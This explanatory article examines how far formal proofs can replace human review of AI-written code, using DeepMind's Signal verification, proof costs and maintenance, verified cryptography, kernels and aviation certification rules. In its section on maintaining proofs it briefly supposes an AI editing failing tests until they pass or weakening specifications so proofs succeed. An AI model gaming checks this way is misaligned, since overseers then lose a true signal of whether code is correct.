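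Tom's Hardware describes "a complete formal proof of the code" for Signal's encryption and concludes that Signal is safe. But *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* (The Indian Express) reports that DeepMind analysed only portions of the protocol, and *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* (UA.News) says the work did not cover the entire app.

The reports differ mainly because the proof is unusually deep but fairly narrow. Unlike earlier proofs about Signal, it runs from the security goals down to single machine instructions. But it covers only the libsignal library, built for one type of processor and operating system, with some extra code to make it run. It leaves out the rest of the app, which displays, stores and backs up messages. A fault there could reveal a message without breaking the encryption.

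The proof also doesn't verify the low-level cryptographic components. According to Libnanews, it represents them by contracts and assumptions, so it takes for granted that the routine that encrypts a block of data works correctly. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. PQXDH should keep messages secret even from an attacker with a quantum computer, but its check on who is at the other end still relies on a problem that such a computer could solve.

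DeepMind, as quoted in ETV Bharat, also claims the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed protocol "like this". The claim depends heavily on what "like this" means. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, describes how the company Cryspen had already helped Signal formally analyse the design and implementation of its new ratchet. Cryspen began working with Signal on PQXDH in 2023. DeepMind's work is new in the depth of its proof and the amount of code it covers at once.

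Anyone who relies on the result has to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the goals and the machine. That is three times the length of seL4's C code, but only 0.4% of the Lean code, and the description of the processor can be reused for other programs. People may have had more to examine in the 1% that the agents flagged, which would be about 65,000 lines if it means 1% of all the Lean code.

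### The test with two old bugs

In a separate copy of the code, the DeepMind team also reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed earlier. For each one, according to ETV Bharat, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure.

This is more informative than a failed proof, which may mean only that the AI hasn't found the right argument.

The experiment also served as mutation testing of the specifications, which excluded both bugs. But two bugs are a small sample, and specifications that excluded only half of all such bugs would still have a one-in-four chance of excluding both. Known bugs may also be easier to exclude than unknown ones, since the experts could have had them in mind when they reviewed the specifications.

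The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, which is unsurprising for a protocol that specialists have studied for years. The main benefit to Signal is therefore greater confidence in that code. Companies with less carefully checked code might learn more from a similar project, but they would probably have to fix many faults before any proof could succeed.

### What the Signal proofs cost

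UA.News reports that DeepMind worked for free and did not disclose its costs, and appgefahren's *Google DeepMind bestätigt Sicherheit des Signal-Protokolls* adds that the amount of computing is also unknown. Both mention that earlier verification work on Signal, done without AI, made the project faster. The cost would also depend on the number of experts and the hours they worked. The project's four weeks are calendar time, so they can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, which measure labor.

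The project therefore shows that AI can write a proof of this size, but not that an ordinary company could afford one. According to The Indian Express, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before DeepMind can extend the method to all the world's software.

In a separate project on Signal, Chuyue Sun and colleagues estimated that the AI's work took half a day and cost less than $500, compared with five months for three specialists. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, those fifteen months of work would cost $250,000, making the AI about 500 times cheaper. A reduction that large would be more than enough for the 200-line component at the start of this section.

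How far this ratio applies elsewhere depends on what the specialists and the AI each started with. Specialists who spend months on a proof also work out what to prove, which definitions to use and which approaches fail. An AI that is given those results has a much easier task. In Sergey's project, where the AI and the person worked out a new proof together, the ratio was only four or five. A company that begins without specifications should expect a ratio closer to Sergey's at first, and a better one once it has specifications and libraries to build on.

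As proofs become cheaper to write, the time people spend on specifications makes up more of the total cost. Suppose that proving a component costs $50,000, of which $5,000 pays for people to write and review the specification. If AI makes the remaining $45,000 of work 500 times cheaper, the total falls to $5,090, about a tenth of the original cost. Making the AI even cheaper would save at most another $90. Larger savings have to come from specifications that are shorter, easier to read or reusable.

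### Keeping proofs up to date

Programs change, so a company has to keep paying for proofs after the first one. How much has to be proved again depends on whether a change affects only a function's code or also its specification. Suppose a function finds the largest element of a list, and a programmer rewrites its loop to start at the end of the list. The old invariant, that `best` is the largest of the first i elements, is now false, so the loop needs a new invariant and a new proof. The postcondition is the same, so proofs about code that calls the function still hold. If the programmer instead lets the function accept an empty list and return 0 for it, the specification changes too, and the tool has to check every caller again.

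Small code changes can require a lot of proof work if many parts of the proof depend on the same fact. While the seL4 team was still working on its proof, it added a feature that affected less than 5% of the code. Repairing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that much of the proof relied on.

Proofs can also break when the code stays the same. This happened to Ochem's old SPARK proof, which an AI agent repaired in about an hour. Lean projects have a similar problem because the tools they combine may each need a different version of Lean.

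AI is especially well suited to repairing proofs when neither the code nor the specification has changed. Any new proof that the checker accepts is as good as the old one, so nobody has to read it. Repairing tests is riskier, because an AI that changes a failing test until it passes may have removed the only sign of a real fault.

If a proof fails after the code has changed, the change may have introduced a bug. The AI should then repair the code, but it could instead weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. As with the original proof, the precaution is to keep the specification where the AI can't edit it. A person then needs to be involved only when the specification has to change.

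Proofs about machine code break more easily than proofs about source code. A new version of the compiler may choose different instructions or put data in different places, even when the source is unchanged. The 1.2 million lines about Signal's protocol should be unaffected, because they concern only the protocol. Much of the other 5.3 million lines may need repair after each release of libsignal. Agents wrote them in four weeks and can presumably repair them faster, but DeepMind's announcement covers only one version of the library, and the cost of keeping the proofs up to date through a year of releases is unknown.

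A proof about source code avoids this problem but relies on the compiler being correct. *Aeneas*, a tool for verifying Rust programs, works this way. Rust's rules prevent one part of a program from changing data while another part is using it. Aeneas can therefore treat a function that changes a list in place as one that takes the old list and returns a new one. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that the resulting model has no pointers or memory, so the proofs don't have to account for them.

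Aeneas also keeps the proofs in separate files, so programmers can work on ordinary Rust code without invariants and hints in it while the AI maintains the proofs. Dafny and Verus put the code and proofs in the same file, which makes it easier to see why a line is correct but harder to protect the specification from an AI that is editing the code.

### Old code and new code

Signal's code already existed when DeepMind's agents were asked to prove it correct. Proving existing code is harder in several ways than proving new code. The programmers chose whatever was fast or convenient, and the AI has to prove the code as they wrote it. If the code contains bugs, no proof exists until somebody fixes them. Often nobody has written down what the code should do, and users may depend on behaviour that the programmers never intended.

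An AI that writes new code can choose a version that is easy to prove correct. Kani ran for more than an hour on Firecracker's greatest common divisor function without producing a result, but an AI that needed a Kani proof could look for a different algorithm. Even the seL4 team had this advantage to some extent, because it designed the kernel and the proof together.

Freedom to choose can also make programs worse, because the easiest sorting function to prove correct may be too slow to use. In *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating AI agents for Lean, one agent writes the code and leaves the proof to others. Its instructions put correctness first, an efficient algorithm second, and a structure that makes the proof easier third. It may not make the program slower just to simplify the proof, and it can't edit the specification or the theorem.

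The same instructions forbid the agent to use floating-point numbers, functions that might never finish, or calls to code in other languages that Lean can't examine. These rules let Lean's kernel check everything, but they exclude most scientific software, as well as programs that depend on existing C libraries.

Cryptographic libraries are a practical middle case, because a company can replace one function at a time. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes new code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The team converts the published standard for an algorithm into a specification, uses Aeneas to convert the Rust code into a model, and proves that the two agree. AI agents help with the proofs. The standard already exists, so nobody has to work out what the function should do, and its writers have an interest in making it exact.

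The argument for replacing human review is about newly written AI code, and the evidence on cost fits that case poorly. The vericoding benchmark tests new code, but only in small pieces with a specification provided. The Signal proof is realistic in size but covers old code that experts had already studied closely. CompCert4Lean is large and new, but there was already a complete proof to copy. Lean-zip comes closest, because an AI wrote both the program and its proofs. But it too began from an existing program with tests, and its proofs did not cover the code where the fuzzers found faults.

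Most code that AI writes at work is unlike these examples. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request changed 61 lines of a larger program. A proof about those lines depends on what the functions they call will do. If the program has no specifications, somebody has to write them for everything the first change touches, so that change takes the most work to prove. Later changes to the same part of the program can reuse those specifications, so proof is most likely to be worth the effort in code that many other parts depend on and that changes often while its purpose stays the same.

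## Which kinds of software meet the conditions today

Proof works best for programs whose job is small, exactly defined and stays the same for years, and whose failures do expensive damage. Companies already ship proved code of this kind to billions of devices. A few programs, such as mathematical functions of one 32-bit number, qualify instead because they can be tested on every possible input. Most other software fails at least one of the four conditions, usually the one on specification.

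### Cryptographic routines

Public standards define what cryptographic routines must do. The ML-KEM standard, for example, specifies how two computers agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer shouldn't be able to work out. Cryptographic code is hard to check by reading or testing because it often splits large numbers into pieces and must carry correctly between them. A wrong carry may affect so few inputs that random tests would never find it.

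HACL* is a cryptographic library from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The project's goal, according to Ahman and colleagues, was to produce verified replacements for the software that encrypts web traffic. Its developers write each HACL* routine in F*, a language for proofs, and use a tool to translate it into C. They prove that the code matches the standard, that it never touches memory it shouldn't, and that secrets don't influence which branch it takes or which address it reads. Firefox, Linux and Python include some of these routines.

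Fiat-Crypto does a narrower job than HACL*. Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* lists hashing, signatures and key agreement among HACL*'s functions, but only field arithmetic for Fiat-Crypto, which means adding and multiplying remainders after division by a large prime. A developer gives Fiat-Crypto the prime, such as 2^255 − 19, and the size of the machine's integers, and it generates the code. The generator has a proof of correctness that covers every routine it produces, so nobody has to read the long sequences of multiplications and carries. Google's Chrome browser uses some of these routines.

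In Microsoft's SymCrypt, programmers write ordinary Rust and AI agents write most of the proofs. Microsoft reports complete proofs for its ML-KEM code and for SHA-3, a hashing algorithm, both of which run in the preview versions of Windows. People read the Lean version of each standard and the final theorems. The Lean version copies the structure of the published standard so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line. For example, one step of ML-KEM is written as three nested loops over 256 numbers in both. The Lean version also runs, so the team can try it on the official test examples. A web page shows programmers each theorem with its assumptions, so they can notice a wrong precondition or a guarantee that is too weak.

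Other companies also use AI for this work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using AI provers from Harmonic and Logical Intelligence to verify production Rust code.

Apple published its proofs of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures, in May 2026. Its library, corecrypto, runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. The proof for each algorithm has four steps:

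1. Engineers translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, and a tool confirmed that the two agree.
2. A second tool translated the Cryptol into Isabelle.
3. Engineers translated the published standard into Isabelle by hand and proved it equal to the translated code, in more than 50,000 proof steps.
4. They proved that each routine hand-written in the processor's own instructions equals the C routine it replaces.

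The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. The omission could have produced wrong output in rare cases, and Apple says its existing tests might not have detected the problem. The engineers also found and fixed an error in someone else's proof.

Apple's proof still assumes that the C compiler is correct. One tool couldn't handle every message length in ML-DSA, so Apple tested that part instead. Apple also used tests and simulation to look for information leaks, and it kept independent review. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes a stronger guarantee against leaks, a proof that code for Intel-type processors meets its specification and resists timing attacks. But some leaks come from the processor's own shortcuts and don't show in the source code. Microsoft uses a tool called Revizor to search for these in the finished binary.

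Proving these routines correct hasn't made them slow. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, by Kostic, Becker and colleagues, reports that the verified ML-KEM code in Amazon's library improved performance by a factor of 2.08 to 2.78 on the company's Graviton processors. The effort of proving the code correct is bearable because so many products share one library.

### Compilers and small operating-system kernels

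CompCert's theorem is that the compiled program does only what the C source allows. The theorem applies only if the source avoids operations that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, which was the fault in Heartbleed. It doesn't show that the source is correct, so a pricing program that charges the wrong price will still do so after CompCert compiles it.

MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, has used the formally verified C compiler CompCert for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. In such industries, people may have to inspect a compiler's output, so a proof of the compiler reduces how much they have to read. People still read the C program, and someone had to check the definitions of C and the processor that the proof relies on. The bugs that testers found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

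The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code does only what an abstract description of the kernel allows. Further proofs show that, in a correctly configured system, one program can't change or read another's data without permission. In an American military research programme, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave professional attackers full control of one compartment of its computer. The attackers couldn't reach the flight software from there.

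seL4's isolation proofs don't cover leaks through timing, and the kernel's proofs assume that the hardware and start-up code work correctly. People also have to review how a system's designers divide it into compartments. seL4 could qualify because it is tiny, whereas Linux has tens of millions of lines and its developers add features in every release.

### Access control, file formats and circuits

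An access-control engine decides whether a user may do something, such as open a document. Cedar is Amazon's language for writing the rules, each of which either permits or forbids certain requests. Amazon's developers proved in Lean that the engine denies every request that no rule permits, and every request that a rule forbids, even if other rules permit it.

De Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Amazon verified the Cedar engine. The proofs cover a Lean model of the engine, but a separate Rust program handles customers' requests. The developers run both versions on randomly generated rules and requests and compare the answers. The production engine therefore relies on testing, though the Lean model provides an unusually good standard to test against. The developers reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing another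 21. They still review the Rust code, and each customer has to check its own rules, because even a perfect engine will apply a mistaken rule, such as one that lets every employee read the salary file.

Message and file formats suit proof because a program can decide exactly which inputs are valid. EverParse, another product of Project Everest, takes a description of a format and generates C code that accepts only valid messages and never reads past the end of the data. Microsoft uses this code in the networking software that connects its cloud customers' virtual machines. People must still read the format description and make sure that the rest of the program uses the generated code. In lean-zip, for example, the proofs covered the compression code but not the archive reader.

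Hardware designers adopted proof early because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. They describe circuits in languages much like programming languages, and a circuit has a fixed number of memory cells, so model checking is often feasible. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes how researchers at SRI International worked with the avionics company Rockwell Collins in the 1990s to apply a proof assistant to a microprocessor with about 500,000 transistors. Apple has used formal verification in chip development for over 15 years and has applied it to a cryptographic circuit since 2019.

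These proofs usually cover one unit of a chip, such as the multiplier. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and serious faults often arise from how its units interact. Engineers therefore still review designs and simulate whole chips. They also test finished chips for manufacturing defects, which a proof about the design can't rule out.

### Domains that qualify in part

**Distributed protocols** often have short safety rules, such as "no two servers ever disagree about an order", and proving that a design follows such a rule is practical. De Moura reports that Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants for simpler protocols within minutes. Amazon's engineers have model-checked designs for years and once found a database fault that appeared only after 35 steps. But most companies prove the design and then write the code separately, so people still have to review whether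 the code follows the design.

Guaranteeing that the servers will eventually answer is harder. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one server may crash. Any proof that the servers will eventually answer therefore needs an assumption about the network or a random choice in the protocol.

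**Smart contracts**, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, are small and deterministic, and mistakes in them are expensive. They meet the coverage and cost conditions well, but their specifications can fail to rule out an economic attack. Suppose a contract lends up to 70% of the market value of a customer's tokens, and someone has proved that it never lends more. An attacker deposits a million tokens worth $1 each, buys enough on a small exchange to push the price briefly to $10, and borrows $7 million. When the price falls back, the contract has $1 million of security for a $7 million loan, even though it met its specification throughout. Sergey's proof about the language Move rules out a class of programming errors in every contract written in it, but doesn't show whether a contract's rules make financial sense.

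**Databases** have clear rules against the worst failures. De Moura wants a version of SQLite, the database inside nearly every phone, with proofs that a crash can't corrupt the data and that no reader sees a half-finished transaction. This is still a goal. The proofs would have to cover every moment at which the power might fail, and they would depend on whether disks have really stored data when they report that it is safe. People also want a database to be fast, which they can only check by measuring.

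**Translations of old code** can use the old program as their specification. Apple proved that its hand-written instructions are equivalent to the C routines they replace, which shows that this works for small pieces of code. For large programs, companies still rely on tests, as Bun's developers did. The need for such checks is great because AI is already used to modernise large amounts of old code. De Moura mentions that Amazon used it on 40 million lines of COBOL, an old business language, for Toyota.

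The old program is an imperfect specification because it includes bugs. If a payroll program rounds every payment down by a cent, the new program must do the same to be proved equivalent. Somebody has to decide which oddities to keep, and other programs may depend on some of them.

### Domains that mostly fail

**User interfaces** fail the specification condition. A developer can prove that "undo" restores the previous document, or that the program never deletes a file without asking. But no formula describes whether people understand the confirmation question. If a program asks so often that users click "yes" without reading, it meets the specification and people still lose their files. Developers have to observe real users to discover this.

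**Business applications** do not meet the conditions because their requirements keep changing. If an insurer changes its discounts every month, people have to check a new specification every month, and it may be as long as the code. Managers also often discover what they want only after they use a first version. Some rules do last, such as the rule that the lines of an invoice add up to its total, and these may be worth proving.

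**Machine-learned components** exist largely because nobody could write down the rule they should follow. No one has defined exactly, in terms of pixels, which pictures contain a pedestrian. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that the behaviour of an aircraft system that learned from data may be hard to describe fully in requirements.

Proof is possible when a program's inputs have a plain meaning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks made for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. One property was that a network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so people could state the condition exactly. For camera images, researchers can usually prove only that small changes to one picture don't change the answer, which covers very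 few of the pictures the system will receive.

**Controllers for physical machines** can have excellent software proofs but fail the trusted-base condition, because their safety depends on a model of the physical world. Suppose a car's controller is proved to brake early enough to stop before an obstacle, assuming a dry road. The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 30 metres per second, the car needs about 56 metres on a dry road that allows a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but 225 metres on ice that allows only 2. The proof is still valid on ice, but its assumption is false there, so the car brakes too late and hits the obstacle.

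Engineers can assume less grip, but a car that always drives as if on ice would be too slow to use. They can also have the car measure its grip while driving and slow down when grip falls below the assumed level. The proof then depends on the sensor's accuracy instead. Road tests remain necessary because no proof about the software can confirm that the model of the road is accurate.

### Guarantees for part of a program

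A program that nobody can fully specify may still have properties worth proving. Nobody can define correct behaviour for a whole web browser, but the property "never reads memory it shouldn't" is exact and rules out many of the most serious attacks. Rust guarantees this property for all code outside its `unsafe` blocks. According to Lean's June 2026 presentation, unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, and programmers use ordinary comments to explain why their unsafe code is safe. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets developers write these explanations as Lean specifications and prove them.

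A partial guarantee can also cover privacy. Amazon's Clean Rooms service lets companies analyse combined data without seeing one another's records. It uses *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that no single person's data noticeably changes a published result. The noise must follow an exact probability distribution, and mistakes in generating it have exposed private data in other systems. Lean's presentation describes SampCert, more than 12,000 lines of Lean that prove the noise generators correct. The privacy guarantee does not depend on specifying which analyses are useful.

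Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* recommends proving memory isolation, access control and the boundaries around cryptography. Galois sells verification, but the choice is sensible because these parts limit the damage the rest of the software can do. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly called for strict rules that limit what AI-written code can do even if an attacker has compromised it. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* says these controls should be fixed rules and code, so that no AI has to restrain another AI.

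A web shop shows how the parts can fit together. Suppose it has a payment ledger and a page that recommends products. For each order, the ledger stores a fixed price and the amounts charged and refunded so far, in whole cents. Only two operations can change those amounts:

```
charge(order):
    if charged[order] == 0:
        charged[order] := price[order]

refund(order, amount):    # amount must be positive
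    if amount <= charged[order] - refunded[order]:
        refunded[order] := refunded[order] + amount
```

The invariant is 0 ≤ refunded ≤ charged ≤ price for every order. Each operation preserves it:

- **Charging** changes something only if the amount charged is 0. By the invariant, the amount refunded is then 0 as well, so raising the charge to the price breaks nothing. If the customer's device repeats a request because the reply got lost, the amount is no longer 0 and the ledger doesn't charge again.
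- **Refunding** adds at most charged − refunded, so the new total can't exceed the amount charged. The subtraction can't overflow because neither number is negative and the first is at least as large. Writing the test as `refunded + amount <= charged` would have reintroduced the midpoint bug.

Each operation must also lock the order while it runs, or two simultaneous refunds could both pass the check. If the database rejects all other changes to the ledger, no customer's refunds can exceed the payments the ledger records for that customer, whatever the rest of the shop's code does. This limit would hold even if an AI rewrote the recommendation page every hour without human review.

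No postcondition describes a good recommendation, so the company has to judge the page by what customers buy. But it can limit the AI's code to receiving a list of products and returning up to ten product numbers. Separate, reviewed code then discards anything out of stock and draws the page. Without this restriction, the AI's unreviewed code could display a fake payment form and collect card numbers without violating the ledger's invariant.

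People at this shop would still have to read the invariant, the permissions and the code that draws the page, and check the prices. If someone enters a €900 laptop at €9, the ledger correctly charges €9. The proof covers only the shop's own records, so someone would also have to compare these with the bank's.

### Code that people already don't read

None of the projects above has dropped human review altogether. Even where AI writes the proofs, as at Microsoft, people review the specification and the theorems. The closest precedent for unread code comes from cars and aircraft, where engineers often draw a controller as a diagram and a *code generator* turns it into C. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* describes such output as code that no person reads or modifies. MISRA, a consortium that writes rules for safety-related software, has moved its guidelines for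 this code into a separate document. Some rules serve no purpose in code that nobody reads, such as the rule against names in which the letter l could be mistaken for the digit 1.

The engineers read and test the diagram instead. MISRA (2025) explains that ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, lets them run unit and integration tests on it. The standard also requires *back-to-back testing*, in which they run the same test cases on the diagram and the generated code and compare the results. MISRA warns that a generator can produce code with undefined behaviour, and says that criteria similar to those for handwritten code can apply to generated code.

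This resembles the scheme in which people read specifications and leave the implementation to AI. But a diagram determines nearly everything the program does, whereas a specification may leave an AI many choices. Engineers can also study and test a conventional generator for years because it is a fixed program, while an AI may write different code each time it gets the same request. A proof about each AI-written program would have to replace that long experience.

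### What a proof may replace in aviation

Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, developers turn the aircraft's needs into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements for individual functions, and then into code. People review each step, and tests show that the finished program meets the requirements. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that, since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to code that failed to implement its requirements. However, some projects spent up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work.

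A supplement called DO-333 lets companies use proofs as evidence:

| Usual activity | With a proof |
|---|---|
| Test that each function meets its low-level requirements | A proof may replace the tests |
| Test abnormal inputs | A proof may replace the tests |
| Measure which code the tests ran | Four other checks replace the measurement |
| Test the software on the aircraft's computer | Airbus still does this |
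| Look for missing requirements | Tools help, but people complete the review |
| Look for code that serves no requirement | People review, or use a method other than proof |

The four checks that replace the measurement of code coverage are:

- **Verification evidence.** The proof covers each requirement completely, and somebody has justified every assumption, such as the range of values from a sensor.
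- **Completeness.** The requirements specify an output for every input.
- **Data flow.** No output depends on an input that it shouldn't depend on.
- **Extraneous code.** The program contains nothing that serves no requirement.

The supplement doesn't accept a formal tool for the last check. According to Moy and Ledinot, this is because any practical tool would miss some unnecessary code, as one would expect from Rice's theorem, and the standard doesn't allow tools that miss what they are supposed to find.

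Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests for software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers wrote each function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions, then wrote the C code, and a tool tried to prove that the code met the requirements. Engineers then analysed the compiler's output to make sure it preserved the proved properties. They also reviewed the requirements by hand for completeness, and an independent reviewer read the source code to find parts that could never run. The whole process took less effort than unit testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat the proofs after a change.

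Dassault Aviation tried proofs on the flight-control software of its Falcon jets, whose C code comes from a generator. An analysis of the possible range of each variable proved about 85% of the required properties, and other proof tools handled the rest. Setting this up took roughly a person-month, as much as the manual analysis for one release, so the company saved no labor on the first release but about a person-month on each one after that.

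Both companies used formal methods to replace testing and analysis more than human review. The rules would let them go further, because DO-333 also allows a formal analysis to replace a review, as AdaCore notes. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) adds that companies may claim certification credit for proofs about machine code. DeepMind's agents produced proofs of this kind for Signal. But a machine can replace human review only of something stated precisely, and Airbus wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot observe that the errors found in aircraft already in service tend to be in the requirements.

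### Rules for AI-written code

Before an aviation company can skip checking a tool's output, it normally has to *qualify* the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its purpose. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, considers this infeasible for language models at present, so their output needs tracing and review. Seres works for Astra Labs, which develops AI for this market and would benefit from a more favorable assessment of the models.

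In 2026 EASA said that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. A company could then qualify the proof checker without having to trust the AI, just as the host in proof-carrying code didn't need to trust the code's author. People would still have to check the requirements.

Aviation has separate rules for AI that runs in the aircraft. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a proposal on the trustworthiness of such systems, in line with the European Union's AI Act. Learned behaviour raises different difficulties from ordinary AI-written code, because people can seldom specify learned behaviour but can often specify ordinary code.

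The rules for embedded software seem to require more human review. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, reports that MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, with mandatory peer review, static analysis and unit tests. MISRA's January 2025 introduction to generated code covers only code generated from diagrams and doesn't mention language models, so this claim rests on Parasoft's account.

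### The domains compared

In this table, "yes" means at least one product in use meets the condition for the part its developers chose to prove or test completely. "Partly" means an important gap remains.

| Domain | Coverage | Specification | Trusted base | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of one 32-bit number | Yes | Yes | Partly: rounding mode, compiler | Yes |
| Cryptographic routines | Yes | Yes | Partly: timing leaks, compiler | Yes |
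| Compilers | Yes | Yes | Partly: parser, assembler | Partly: high-risk uses only |
| Small operating-system kernels | Yes | Yes | Partly: hardware, start-up code | Partly: high-risk uses only |
| Access-control engines | Partly: proved model, tested product | Yes, but not for customers' rules | Partly: runtime, link to the model | Yes |
| Compression and file formats | Yes | Yes, except for quality of compression | Partly: runtime, surrounding code | Yes |
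| Hardware circuits | Yes for units, no for whole chips | Yes for units | Partly: manufacturing | Yes |
| Distributed protocols | Partly: designs more than code | Partly: safety more than progress | Partly: networks, disks | Partly: designs only |
| Smart contracts | Yes | Partly: economic attacks | Partly: outside prices | Yes |
| Databases | Partly | Partly: speed | Partly: disks | No |
| Translations of old code | Partly: small routines | Partly: old bugs | Partly: both languages' definitions | Partly: small routines |
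| User interfaces | Partly | No | Partly: browsers, devices | No |
| Business applications | Partly | No: requirements change | Partly: outside services | No |
| Machine-learned components | No, except very small networks | No | Partly: numerical rounding | No |
| Controllers for physical machines | Yes for the software | Partly | No: model of the physical world | Partly: aircraft and similar uses |
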